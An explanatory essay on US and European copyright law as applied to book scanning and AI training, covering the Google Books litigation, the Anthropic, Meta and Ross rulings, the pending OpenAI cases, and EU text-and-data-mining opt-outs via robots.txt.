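In 2004 Google began making agreements with large research libraries, including Harvard, Oxford and the New York Public Library, to scan their books. It did not ask the copyright owners for permission. According to the Authors Guild's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015), Google copied at least four million copyrighted books without a licence.

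Google scanned every page, converted the images to text and indexed the words. Anyone could then search the whole collection for a word and get a list of the books that contained it, with a count for each. A second tool, Ngrams, showed how often writers had used a phrase over the centuries, so users could see when "the United States is" overtook "the United States are". In return for supplying books, each library could download digital copies of them.

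### Three snippets at a time

For a book in copyright, a search also brought up as many as three "snippets" of text around the search term. Google designed the display so that nobody could piece a book together from them. The Second Circuit's *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), the main appeals ruling on the project, lists the limits:

- A snippet was normally an eighth of a page, or three lines on a page of 24.
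- A search showed only one snippet from any page. Repeating it, even from another computer, brought up the same three.
- Google permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, which came to more than a fifth of the text.
- It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, because a single snippet might be all the reader wanted.
- From 2005, copyright owners could use an online form to remove a book from snippet view.

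A determined reader could still collect more snippets by searching for different words. Lawyers for the authors who sued Google had researchers do this for weeks. The researchers never recovered as much as 16 per cent of any book, and most of the snippets were scattered at random through the text.

### A settlement for people who never agreed

Authors and publishers sued Google in 2005. After two years of negotiation, the two sides announced a settlement that went far beyond search. Under the 2009 revision, Google could sell subscriptions to the whole database, sell online access to single books and put advertisements on their pages.

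Copyright owners would receive 63 per cent of the revenue. Google would keep 10 per cent for its costs and pass 70 per cent of the rest to a new registry, which would look for the owners and pay them. Google would also pay at least $60 for each book it had already scanned, and up to $300 if few owners claimed.

The lawsuit was a class action, so the settlement would bind everyone who owned the American copyright in a covered book, unless they opted out. Google would need the owners' permission to display books still in print, but it could sell out-of-print books until an owner objected. This default gave the deal much of its value, because many out-of-print books are orphan works, whose owners nobody can find to ask for consent.

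About 6,800 class members opted out of the settlement, and most of the roughly 500 submissions to the court were objections. In *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, Judge Denny Chin (2011) refused to approve it. He found the money reasonable and thought a digital library would benefit many people, but he was troubled by how the settlement would affect owners who stayed silent.

In an ordinary class settlement, a class member who does nothing gives up her claim for past harm. Under the Google Books settlement, she would also have given Google a licence to sell her book in future. One objector wrote about *Dust and Snow*, her late grandfather's self-published memoir. Because he had died, Google would probably have treated the book as an orphan work, although the family knew that his three daughters owned the copyright.

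Nobody in the negotiations had the authority to grant such a licence, because the authors and publishers could license only their own books. A judge's approval could not supply that authority either, because it could settle only the dispute before the court, which was about search and snippets. Google's lawyer conceded that the company would not have tried to defend selling whole books without permission.

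Chin also doubted that the negotiators had represented everyone fairly. Many academic authors cared more about access than profit, and the parties had little incentive to find missing owners because Google could exploit every unclaimed book. The deal would also have given Google a near-monopoly, because competitors that scanned the same orphan books would have risked statutory damages.

He urged the parties to try an opt-in settlement instead, which would have met many of the objections but left out the orphan books. He thought Congress should decide what to do with those, though bills on orphan works had already failed in 2006 and 2008.

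The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence to achieve what the settlement had attempted. According to Samuelson, who had objected to the settlement, the overwhelming majority of responses were negative, and the plan failed. Google probably had little need for the licence by then, since courts were letting it run its book search engine without paying for one.

Under Chin's reasoning, a class settlement with an AI company could pay authors for past copying but could not easily license future training on books whose copyright owners never replied. A legislature can allow such use by default, as the EU did when it let companies mine works whose owners have not opted out.

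### The four factors

In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that a non-profit digital library could offer full-text search as fair use. Libraries had set up HathiTrust to pool the scans Google had made for them, and its search showed no text from the books. Google did show text and was a profit-making company, so the court had to decide whether those differences mattered. In October 2015 it ruled for Google, in an opinion by Judge Pierre Leval.

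On the first factor, the purpose of the use, Leval found Google's copying highly transformative because it gave people information about books that they could not otherwise get. The snippets added to this by showing how a book used the search term. Someone interested in Einstein's theories might find a book that mentions "Einstein" 39 times, and a snippet could show that Einstein was the author's cat. Leval found that Google's profit motive did not outweigh this purpose, noting that newspapers and book reviewers also quote for profit.

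The nature of the works hardly affected the result. All three authors in the case had written factual books, but Leval said he would have reached the same conclusion about fiction.

Google had copied the books in full, but readers could not have relied on an index with missing pages to find out whether a word appeared in a book. Leval therefore gave more weight to how much text the public could see, and the display limits helped Google most on this point.

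On the fourth factor, the effect on the market, the court accepted that Google would cost authors some sales. A student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio can read "1921" in a snippet and never buy the biography. But copyright protects the biographer's words, not the date. To count against Google, the snippets had to be a significant substitute for the book, and few people would spend weeks collecting scattered fragments of a book they could buy fairly cheaply.

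The authors also claimed lost licence fees, and cited the failed settlement as evidence of a market for such licences. Leval answered that those licences would have let people read substantial parts of the books, which Google's search did not. He took the risk of hacking more seriously. If Google had carelessly exposed its scans to theft, it might have lost its defence. But Google kept the scans on computers cut off from the public internet, and the authors' security expert praised its systems.

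Leval approved snippets only as Google then displayed them, and wrote that showing a coherent block of 16 per cent of a book would raise "a very different question". In effect, he allowed the copying on the condition that Google controlled the output, so the ruling does not make all book scanning legal.

### Lending whole books

The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, also scanned printed books, but it lent out the complete scans. Under controlled digital lending, a library lends no more digital copies at a time than it owns in print. Publishers sued, and in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024) the Second Circuit held that the Archive's lending was not fair use.

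Samuelson attributes the different results to how the copies were used. Google mostly used books as data for its index, while the Archive's borrowers read them. A borrowed scan could substitute for the publisher's e-book, even if the Archive owned the printed copy. By this reasoning, a chatbot that recited chapters of a novel would resemble the Archive more than Google.

### What scanning did to sales

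Authors feared that free scans would replace sales, while Google said that search would help people find books to buy. Nagaraj and Reimers (2023), in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, tested these claims with books from Harvard's Widener Library. Harvard let Google scan only books that were out of copyright, which for American books meant those published before 1923. Google worked through the shelves from 2005 to 2009, mostly in order of convenience, so similar books could go online years apart. The researchers compared the change in a book's sales after scanning with the change in sales of books that Google had never scanned or had not yet scanned.

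The study used sales figures for 9,204 English-language titles. Scanning a book raised its sales by 4.8 per cent and its chance of selling at least one copy in a year by 7.7 percentage points, when the average chance was about 16 per cent. An early draft of the study, *Digitization and the Demand for Physical Works* (Nagaraj and Reimers, 2019), reported a much larger sales increase of about 35 per cent.

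Sales rose most for obscure books, by more than 30 per cent among titles that had sold between 1 and 500 copies in the two years before scanning began. Sales of more popular titles did not change significantly. Authors' other books also sold better, even if Google had not scanned them. Loans of the scanned books at Harvard fell by about 5 per cent. Harvard's readers already had librarians and a good catalogue to help them find books, so they mainly used the scans in place of borrowed copies.

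Nagaraj and Reimers estimate that scanning could earn publishers about $3,750 per book, at a cost to Google of about $16. The estimate of publishers' earnings looks too high because it applies the percentage gain to average sales of about 5,000 copies over nine years, while more than half the books in the sample sold no copies. A few strong sellers account for most of that average, and the study found no significant gain for those books.

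The results are also hard to apply to the books in the lawsuit. Google showed the Harvard books in full because they were out of copyright. Snippets might help sales more because they are a poorer substitute for a book. The researchers expect this, but they lacked the scanning dates to test it properly. However, about half of the sales increase came from new editions, which any publisher could print without permission. A novel still in copyright would get that benefit only if its owner agreed. The study is good evidence that full-text search can help forgotten books, but weak evidence about a recent bestseller. It doesn't show how a chatbot that answers a question without sending anyone to a book would affect sales.

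### Whether the ruling covers training

The Authors Guild and other writers are now suing OpenAI in New York, where trial judges must follow the Second Circuit. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) cites *Google Books* throughout. The company argues that it copied books to derive "broad, unprotectable statistical patterns" of language, and that ChatGPT does not replace the books. Microsoft (2026), in a parallel motion, calls training on books "profoundly transformative". Samuelson also thinks training resembles Google Books.

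The best parallel to AI training is Ngrams, which drew statistics from millions of books and which Leval counted in Google's favour. When the Authors Guild asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, it quoted a commentator's 2008 prediction that Google's engineers could mine the books to build automated translation and voice recognition. The Court declined to hear the case. The ruling dealt with search, snippets and the libraries' copies, so it did not decide whether Google could use the scans to build such products.

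In October 2026 the Copyright Alliance told the judge in the OpenAI case that *Google Books* was distinguishable. It also argued that the Supreme Court had weakened the older fair use decisions in 2023, when it ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph, and the Court held that the foundation's licensing of the portrait to a magazine had much the same purpose as the photograph.

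The most obvious difference is that a search index points a reader to a book, while a text generator can give her something to read instead. Leval also justified Google's copying by the information it provided about the copied books, but a language model trained on a novel mostly produces text that has nothing to do with that novel. Leval wrote that someone who copies for a purpose unrelated to the original must justify the copying. AI developers may have a good justification, but they can't simply rely on Google's.

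OpenAI replies that competition from new, non-infringing books is not a harm that copyright prevents. The legal scholar Matthew Sag agrees, and says the US Justice Department does too. Leval's opinion gives them some support, because he asked whether Google offered a substitute for the original book or an adaptation of it. But he had no reason to consider market dilution, since Google's search engine didn't generate new books.

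The government also wants courts to judge internal training separately from public outputs, according to the law firm Lowenstein's summary, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. This is hard to reconcile with *Google Books*, where Leval discussed search and snippets in turn but judged Google's copying largely by what it let the public see.

OpenAI says that at most 0.00007 per cent of ChatGPT conversation logs, or about one in 1.4 million, reproduced content from the authors' books, typically a few dozen words, which is roughly the length of a snippet. But that figure covers only what users happened to receive, whereas the researchers in the Google case spent weeks trying to get as much text as they could. A fair comparison would require people to try equally hard to extract a chapter from the model.

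Google scanned copies that libraries lent it, while OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, a shadow library. The Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. The trial judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, two cases about AI training, disagreed about how much using pirated copies matters.

Copyright owners have a stronger argument about licence fees than they had in 2015. The licences that authors cited against Google were for reading books, a service Google did not offer. Publishers now sell licences for AI training, so they can point to a market for the disputed use, though the existence of that market does not prove that the developer needed a licence.

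## American rulings on training: Anthropic, Meta and Ross

In June 2025, two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled, two days apart, on whether an AI company could train a language model on books without permission. Anthropic and Meta had both taken books from shadow libraries, and both won on training. But the judges disagreed about piracy and competition from AI-generated books, and one thought most companies in this position should lose. In September 2026, the Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's summaries.

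### Anthropic's library

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, wanted books because good prose in the training data made its models write better. In early 2021 one of its founders downloaded Books3. A few months later he took at least five million copies of books from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in 2022 the company took at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought many of these books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

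In 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to find another source of books. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. He then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic put the scans and the pirated files into a central library and planned to keep them all forever, including books it had decided not to train on.

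The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers sued Anthropic for copying their books. Anthropic argued that it had copied them for a single purpose, training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California instead divided the copying into three uses and applied the fair use factors to each.

He found the training "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He reasoned that authors can charge for a copy of a book, but not for each time a reader remembers it or draws on it in her own writing. He assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had memorised their books almost verbatim, and excused those internal copies as part of the training.

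This part of the ruling depended on what users could see. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had ever given anyone infringing text, because Anthropic filtered Claude's answers. Alsup compared the filters to Google's limits on snippets and said that infringing outputs would make "a different case". He also had no reason to consider models with published weights, which people can run without the developer's filters.

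The authors argued that Anthropic didn't need their books. Alsup accepted that the company could have trained its model without any books, for example by paying staff to write samples of good prose. But he required the copying to be only reasonably necessary, not strictly necessary, and training a language model takes billions of words.

Alsup found that scanning the purchased books was fair on narrower grounds, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for and stayed within the company. The authors might have charged more for a digital edition, but he held that copyright gives them no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book.

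Alsup held that keeping the pirated library was not fair use and that every factor counted against it. Each download replaced a copy that Anthropic could have bought. Anthropic later used some of the files for training, but it had kept the others too, in case they became useful. Alsup ordered a trial on damages and warned that buying a book after stealing it would not remove Anthropic's liability, though it might reduce the damages.

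Under this ruling, a developer can train on a novel if it buys one copy. The novelist earns a single royalty, or nothing if the copy is second-hand.

### Three thousand dollars a book

Alsup then let the three authors represent a class of copyright owners whose books Anthropic had taken from the two largest pirate collections. Statutory damages apply per work, so with about 500,000 works in the class, Anthropic, whose annual revenue Alsup put at more than $1 billion, risked very large damages at trial. Anthropic settled for about $1.5 billion in August 2025 (Hogan Lovells, *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*), and the court approved the settlement in July 2026 (Mills 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*).

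That comes to about $3,000 a work, before lawyers' fees. The table compares it with what a jury could have awarded for 500,000 works:

| | Per work | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $375 million |
| Settlement | $3,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Ordinary maximum | $30,000 | $15 billion |
| Maximum for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $75 billion |

Anthropic paid the authors $3,000 a book, which is four times the minimum statutory award but only a fiftieth of the maximum. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, who shared 24 songs and made no money from them, owed $9,250 a song, about three times as much. But $3,000 is far more than a copy would have cost in a bookshop, or than most novelists could expect to earn from one extra sale.

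The class was much smaller than the seven million files because many files were duplicates and only books whose owners had registered the copyright in time qualified. Authors outside the United States rarely need to register at home, so many of them probably received nothing.

According to Hogan Lovells, the deal resolved only Anthropic's past liability for the pirated works. The deal therefore avoided the main fault that Judge Chin had found in the Google Books settlement, which would have licensed future sales on behalf of owners who never replied. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep the models it had trained on them.

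In the settlement, Anthropic paid for how it got the books, because Alsup had already held that training on them was fair use. Under his ruling, a competitor that bought and scanned the same titles would have owed their authors nothing. It is therefore misleading for Mills to call the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material.

### Meta wins on a thin record

Meta had first tried to license books for its Llama models, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. Only one publisher proposed a price, and Meta found that most publishers didn't own the right to license books for training because it belonged to the individual authors. In spring 2023, after employees took the question to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on LibGen's books. It gave up on licences once it confirmed that LibGen contained most of the titles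 certain publishers could offer.

Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta in the Northern District of California. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote much of his opinion for the benefit of future plaintiffs. He wrote that training on protected works without permission will likely be illegal "in most cases".

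Judge Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative. People read novels for entertainment or education, while they use Llama to edit emails, translate documents and write code. The authors complained that Llama could imitate their styles, but copyright doesn't protect style.

Meta also argued that it had taken only statistical information from the books, as Google had for its search index. Chhabria rejected the comparison because Google's index would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, whereas a language model needs well-written ones. The model learns statistics about word order and word choice, which are how writers express ideas. This is a good answer to developers who say that they copy expression but use none of it, though it affected only the court's analysis of the nature of the works, a fair use factor that rarely decides a case.

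The result depended on market harm. The authors first claimed that Llama could reproduce their books. Meta had trained its models not to do this, and neither side's expert could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the books. The authors' main argument was that they had lost licence fees, which Chhabria refused to count as market harm.

Judge Chhabria thought the thirteen authors suing Meta could have won by arguing market dilution, but they had mentioned it in neither their complaint nor their own motion. Meta's expert testified that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on sales of their books. The authors responded with a few pages from their own expert about AI-generated books on Amazon, but Chhabria found no evidence in them that those books competed with the authors' own. The case was not a class action, so Meta's victory bound only these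 thirteen authors.

Two days later Chhabria dismissed a separate claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Sookman (2025) explains in *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* that the claim failed because Chhabria had already found the copying to be fair use.

### The books Meta may have uploaded

Meta downloaded the shadow libraries with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each user receives pieces of a file from many others. By default, the program also uploads pieces to other users during and after the download, and it favours users who share. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop the uploading after a download finished, but apparently did not stop it during the download.

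The authors said that Meta must therefore have distributed at least some of what it took. Meta replied that this didn't prove it had uploaded any of their books. Neither side had asked for judgment on this claim and the evidence was incomplete, so Chhabria left it open when he ruled for Meta on training. He scheduled a conference for July 2025 to decide how the claim should proceed.

Uploading is harder to defend than training. It infringes the separate right to distribute copies, and a stranger who receives part of a novel through BitTorrent has no particular reason to train a model on it. Chhabria noted testimony that users could change the settings, which weakens any argument by Meta that it had to share in order to download. Meta's position resembles that of Napster's users, who also claimed private reasons for copying while their computers offered the files to everybody else.

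Chhabria mentioned another possible claim, that Meta's downloads had contributed to the shadow libraries' infringement. The plaintiffs hadn't made that claim, and the Supreme Court's later ruling for Cox would make it difficult, because merely helping a known infringer is no longer enough for liability.

### Ross and the headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judicial opinion. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross Intelligence to build a rival that could answer questions asked in ordinary English. Ross's tool searched about ten million judicial opinions, which are free of copyright, and returned relevant passages. It wrote no text of its own, so it was not generative.

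To train the tool, Ross paid a contractor for about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The contractor's writers based many of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, and the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the questions closely resembled. The trial judge compared these headnotes with the opinions and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243. In 2023 he had left fair use to a jury. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, he decided it himself in 2025, against Ross.

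On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit affirmed that decision. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a newcomer had copied a competitor's material for a very similar purpose.

Ross's best argument was that customers never saw the headnotes, because it used them only in training and its tool displayed only public judicial opinions. Brinsa reports that the court accepted this as "arguably" a slight difference, but looked at the training's purpose. Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same, so the use was "minimally transformative, at best".

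The court distinguished *Google Books* because Google's search could lead a reader to buy a book, while Ross wanted customers to leave Westlaw. Ross also cited cases that allowed programmers to copy software to make their own programs work with it. The court answered that those programmers had needed to copy, but Ross could have written its questions from the free judicial opinions. It found that Ross had used the headnotes because they were quicker, which did not justify copying them.

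Ross had copied less than a tenth of 1 per cent of Westlaw's headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and found that Ross had taken more than it needed. Market harm was also easy to show, because Ross had advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at similar prices and some law firms had switched.

The Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to authors' work, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine and did a disservice to fair use. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea, because protecting the wording would give someone control over the idea.

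The objection has some force here, because Westlaw tells its editors to state a point of law accurately, generally in the court's own language and in at most 800 characters where possible, which leaves limited room for invention. The Third Circuit still thought that choosing and phrasing the points took enough creativity for copyright protection. It left open whether a headnote copied word for word from an opinion would be protected, since none of the 2,243 headnotes was copied that way.

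### How far Ross reaches

The Copyright Alliance sees the decision as a threat to chatbot developers, as the title of a commentary by Madigan (2026) shows, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. It also cites the ruling in its brief in the OpenAI litigation, while arguing that training is not transformative. However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit took care to say that this was not a generative AI case, and that lawyers expect to test its reasoning in pending cases almost immediately.

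A general chatbot could probably pass the court's test of purpose, because most people who use one to fix a spreadsheet are not looking for a substitute for a novel. A specialised product is more likely to fail, such as a music generator trained on songs or a service trained on news articles that answers questions about the news. Its developer would be unlikely to win by arguing that customers use a model rather than the copied works themselves.

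Chhabria had similarly allowed that training might be less transformative, though probably still transformative to some degree, if a company designed the model to produce works that competed with its training data. Alsup had distinguished the trial ruling against Ross because Ross's tool was a direct competitor and did not generate text.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on whether the copying was necessary. Alsup excused Anthropic's copying even though it could have trained without books at greater expense, while the Third Circuit counted it against Ross that copying was the easier route. The companies' different purposes explain part of the gap, since a more transformative use can justify more copying. But a developer that could license or commission similar text now has to explain why copying was more than a way to save money.

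Trial rulings do not bind other judges, and the Third Circuit's decision binds only the federal courts in its own region, mainly Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Much of the AI litigation is in California and New York.

The US Copyright Office had taken its own position in May 2025, a few weeks before the two California rulings. It thought that training on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, but that companies would go beyond fair use if they copied vast numbers of works to produce competing material, especially through illegal access. Its report does not bind judges either. It agreed with neither California judge on every disputed point:

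| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross* on appeal | Copyright Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated source | A separate infringement if kept as a library | Relevant, but did not change the result | Not at issue | Counts against fair use but does not decide it |
| Competition without copied output | Not a harm that copyright prevents | Often decisive, if proved | Harm from a direct competitor | Can count as harm |
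| Lost fees for training licences | Do not count | Do not count | Main ground was the rival product | Count where a licensing market exists or is feasible |

### Whether a pirated source matters

Anthropic and Meta both took books from LibGen, but only Anthropic had to pay for it. This is partly because Anthropic kept pirated books it had decided not to use for training, while Chhabria found that all of Meta's identified downloads were ultimately for training.

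The judges also disagreed on principle. Alsup doubted that a company could ever justify pirating a book it could have bought, even if it used the file for training and deleted it at once. He did not need to decide this because Anthropic had kept its files. Chhabria thought that calling the downloads piracy assumed the answer, since fair use determines which copying is unlawful. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library to write an article about shadow libraries.

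Chhabria acknowledged that that researcher would find it harder than Meta to get the books elsewhere. Alsup's view is more convincing for books on sale. A critic's review may be fair use, but she still has to buy or borrow the book. Counting the lost sale is not circular, because a bookshop charges for the copy whatever the buyer plans to do with it.

Chhabria was right that the loss is small, since a few AI companies buying one copy each would not change most authors' incomes. He named another harm that could matter more. If the downloads had brought advertising revenue to the shadow libraries or otherwise kept them running, they would have helped other people get books without paying. The authors had no evidence of this, although one of Meta's own experts said the company had more likely than not contributed to BitTorrent's capacity, depending on its settings.

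Bad faith is a weaker reason to reject fair use. Both judges looked mainly at what the companies did with the books, and Chhabria doubted that a copier's bad faith makes the copy more likely to replace the original. The Third Circuit avoided the issue in a footnote. According to Brinsa, Ross had tried to access Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the terms of service, and the court said that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters, counted against Ross.

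The Copyright Office's position is that knowing use of pirated works should weigh against the developer without deciding the case. A judge could therefore excuse a researcher but not a company. This makes the outcome less predictable than under Alsup's approach, where a developer knows it has to buy a book before copying it.

### Competition without copying

Chhabria's theory of market dilution is the most important idea in the California rulings, although it did not help the authors who sued. In his example, readers would still buy Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson, but a model that can produce endless biographies could take sales from lesser-known writers. Dilution might not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but it could keep the next Agatha Christie from finding enough readers to go on writing. He expected news, gardening guides and typical romance or spy novels to be more exposed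 than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

Alsup had dismissed the same complaint. He reasoned that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also lead to an explosion of competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors against competition. Chhabria called this an "inapt analogy", because one person can use a language model to produce countless books with a tiny fraction of the effort it would otherwise take.

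A publisher that hired ten thousand hack writers could flood the market with books, and no author could sue over it, because the publisher would not have copied anyone's book. Meta had copied books and needed a legal excuse for doing so. The dilution theory prevents a company from using fair use to excuse the copies that made its model good at writing romances, but it does not make the AI-generated romances themselves unlawful.

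Meta and several law professors replied that a model's outputs should count as harm only if they infringe. They relied on the software cases, in which courts accepted competition from new video games. Chhabria answered that the makers of those games had copied code to learn how a console worked and gained nothing from the code's creative expression, whereas a language model writes better because it has trained on good writing. He also thought that a reader who buys a generated romance instead of one written by a person has substituted one for the other, even if the two books share no sentences.

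The US Justice Department sided with Meta on this argument in 2026, when it supported fair use in the OpenAI litigation. The Copyright Office had taken the other side but admitted that the theory was new. Ross told the Third Circuit about the government's statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

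The Third Circuit's ruling gives the dilution theory some indirect support. Ross's answers contained only public judicial opinions, so the court found harm from a product whose output copied nothing from Westlaw. A court that follows the ruling cannot easily hold that non-infringing output is never relevant to market harm. But Ross built one product to replace one service, and the dilution theory requires the larger inference that thousands of unconnected people using a general chatbot will together replace a particular novel.

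An author needs evidence to take that step. Chhabria noted that the thirteen plaintiffs had not shown that Llama could write whole books, that such books competed with theirs, or how many sales they had lost. They also had not compared the existing market with one in which companies could train only on books they were free to use.

The last comparison is the hardest to make. People might also have filled Amazon with romances using a model trained only on out-of-copyright novels, in which case training on modern novels would have caused only part of the harm. Economists who studied file sharing could compare Sweden with its neighbours, or students who had broadband with those who didn't. There is no obvious equivalent here, because readers in every country can buy books written with the same models. An economist could still compare sales in exposed genres with sales of memoirs, but that would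 measure the effect of AI-generated books in general, not the part caused by training on modern novels.

An author doesn't have to show that her own novel improved the model. Removing one book from the training data would change almost nothing, but under the fourth fair use factor, courts consider what would happen if the copying became widespread, so she can rely on the effect of copying all the books together.

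### Fees for a licence to train

Alsup and Chhabria were both willing to assume that a market for training licences might develop, but held that authors had no right to it. Chhabria reasoned that counting lost licence fees as harm would be circular, since every owner could then show harm, so he excluded those fees for any transformative use.

The trial judge in the Ross case, by contrast, had found harm to Thomson Reuters' market for legal AI training data and given it substantial weight (Sag, 2025, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*). His approach is consistent with Chhabria's rule in one respect, because he had found that Ross's use was not transformative.

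Mills reads the Third Circuit as holding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That would change the law substantially, since publishers now sell training licences to several AI companies. Brinsa's more detailed account supports a narrower reading, that the harm came from Ross building a substitute in Westlaw's market. Until another court adopts the broad reading, it is a poor guide to a chatbot developer's legal obligations.

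The Copyright Office would look at each kind of work separately. If a company can readily license what it needs, unlicensed copying should count against it, but if the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, there is no licensing market to harm. This approach is practical, but it can favour owners who are able to organise over those who aren't. A news agency with a sales department would have a stronger case than a retired novelist whose publisher has closed. The approach also doesn't solve the circularity problem, because developers may be buying licences mainly to avoid lawsuits.

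Chhabria's approach could also lead to licences, because if dilution defeats fair use, a company must either pay for the books or train without them. Meta warned that such a ruling would stop the development of language models. Chhabria called this "nonsense". Meta had forecast between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. If books were as valuable for training as Meta said, he reasoned, developers would pay for them, and publishers would start obtaining the necessary rights from their authors.

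He may have underestimated how long that would take. Meta had money to spend and still couldn't find anyone able to sell it a large number of books. But developers could take the books for free at the time, so publishers had little reason to sort out the rights.

### The OpenAI cases in New York

The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is overseeing the combined lawsuits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. In 2026, both companies asked him to rule without a trial that their training was fair use. The Copyright Alliance filed a brief in October supporting the copyright owners' opposition, with a section arguing that the companies should not rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

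The Second Circuit, whose decisions Stein must follow, counted lost licence fees against Texaco for copying journal articles. It later refused to count such fees when concert posters were reprinted in a book on the Grateful Dead, because that use was transformative. Stein will therefore probably have to determine the purpose of the training before he can say whether the licences that publishers now sell matter.

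The New York plaintiffs are better placed than the thirteen authors in California. Chhabria published his list of missing evidence while the New York cases were still in progress, so the plaintiffs had time to collect some of it. They also include newspapers, and he thought news might be especially vulnerable to competition from AI, because readers mostly want an accurate account and care less about who wrote it. Unlike the authors who sued Anthropic, the *New York Times* complains about the chatbot's output as well as its training data.

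Some copyright owners are trying claims that depend less on fair use. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026 and accused it of bypassing technical protections. The American ban on bypassing such protections can apply even without infringement, so a developer might be liable for getting past a paywall even if a court finds its training lawful.

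## An exception with an opt-out: the European rule and the British debate

American judges are deciding whether training that has already happened was fair use. The EU set its rule in a 2019 copyright directive, before chatbots could write competent essays. The directive lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owners opt out. Europeans still disagree about whether this covers training generative models and how owners must opt out.

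### The two mining exceptions

The directive defines mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. In 2019, a typical example might have been a team of biologists searching thousands of papers for links between a gene and a disease.

Article 3, the research exception, overrides contracts as well as opt-outs. If a university subscribes to a journal, the publisher can't use a contract term to stop the university's researchers from mining the articles.

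Article 4, which also covers companies, lets owners opt out. For works on the public web, the directive gives machine-readable means as its example of an appropriate way to do so. Both articles require lawful access, which a miner has if it pays for a subscription or reads a page that the owner has put online for everyone.

Miners owe nothing under either article, so Article 4 is worth something to an owner only if the opt-out works.

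### How a news site opts out

The Hungarian company Like Company runs balatonkornyeke.hu, a site about Lake Balaton. Its articles are free to read, and the company earns its money from advertisements (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). Suppose it wants to keep the articles out of AI training but still have them appear in search results.

The usual method is robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. A crawler that respects the file reads it before fetching any pages and obeys the group of lines headed by its own name. If there is no such group, it obeys the one headed by an asterisk. The line "Disallow: /" means that the crawler should stay away from the whole site.

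Like Company can't address that line to every crawler, because search engines would stop reading its pages, and it needs the visitors they send. So it has had to list AI companies' crawlers by name and keep the list up to date. Google offers a partial solution called Google-Extended. If a site blocks that name, Google's crawler still fetches the pages for search, but Google doesn't use them to train Gemini, its chatbot.

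On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would all read one shared signal, which an Anthropic employee had submitted to the body that sets internet standards. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, gives an example from the draft:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

These lines opt the whole site out of training except for its press kit. The heading names a purpose instead of a crawler, so one group of lines applies to every company that supports the signal. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* explains that the signal governs how companies use the content rather than whether their crawlers may visit, so the site can stay in search results.

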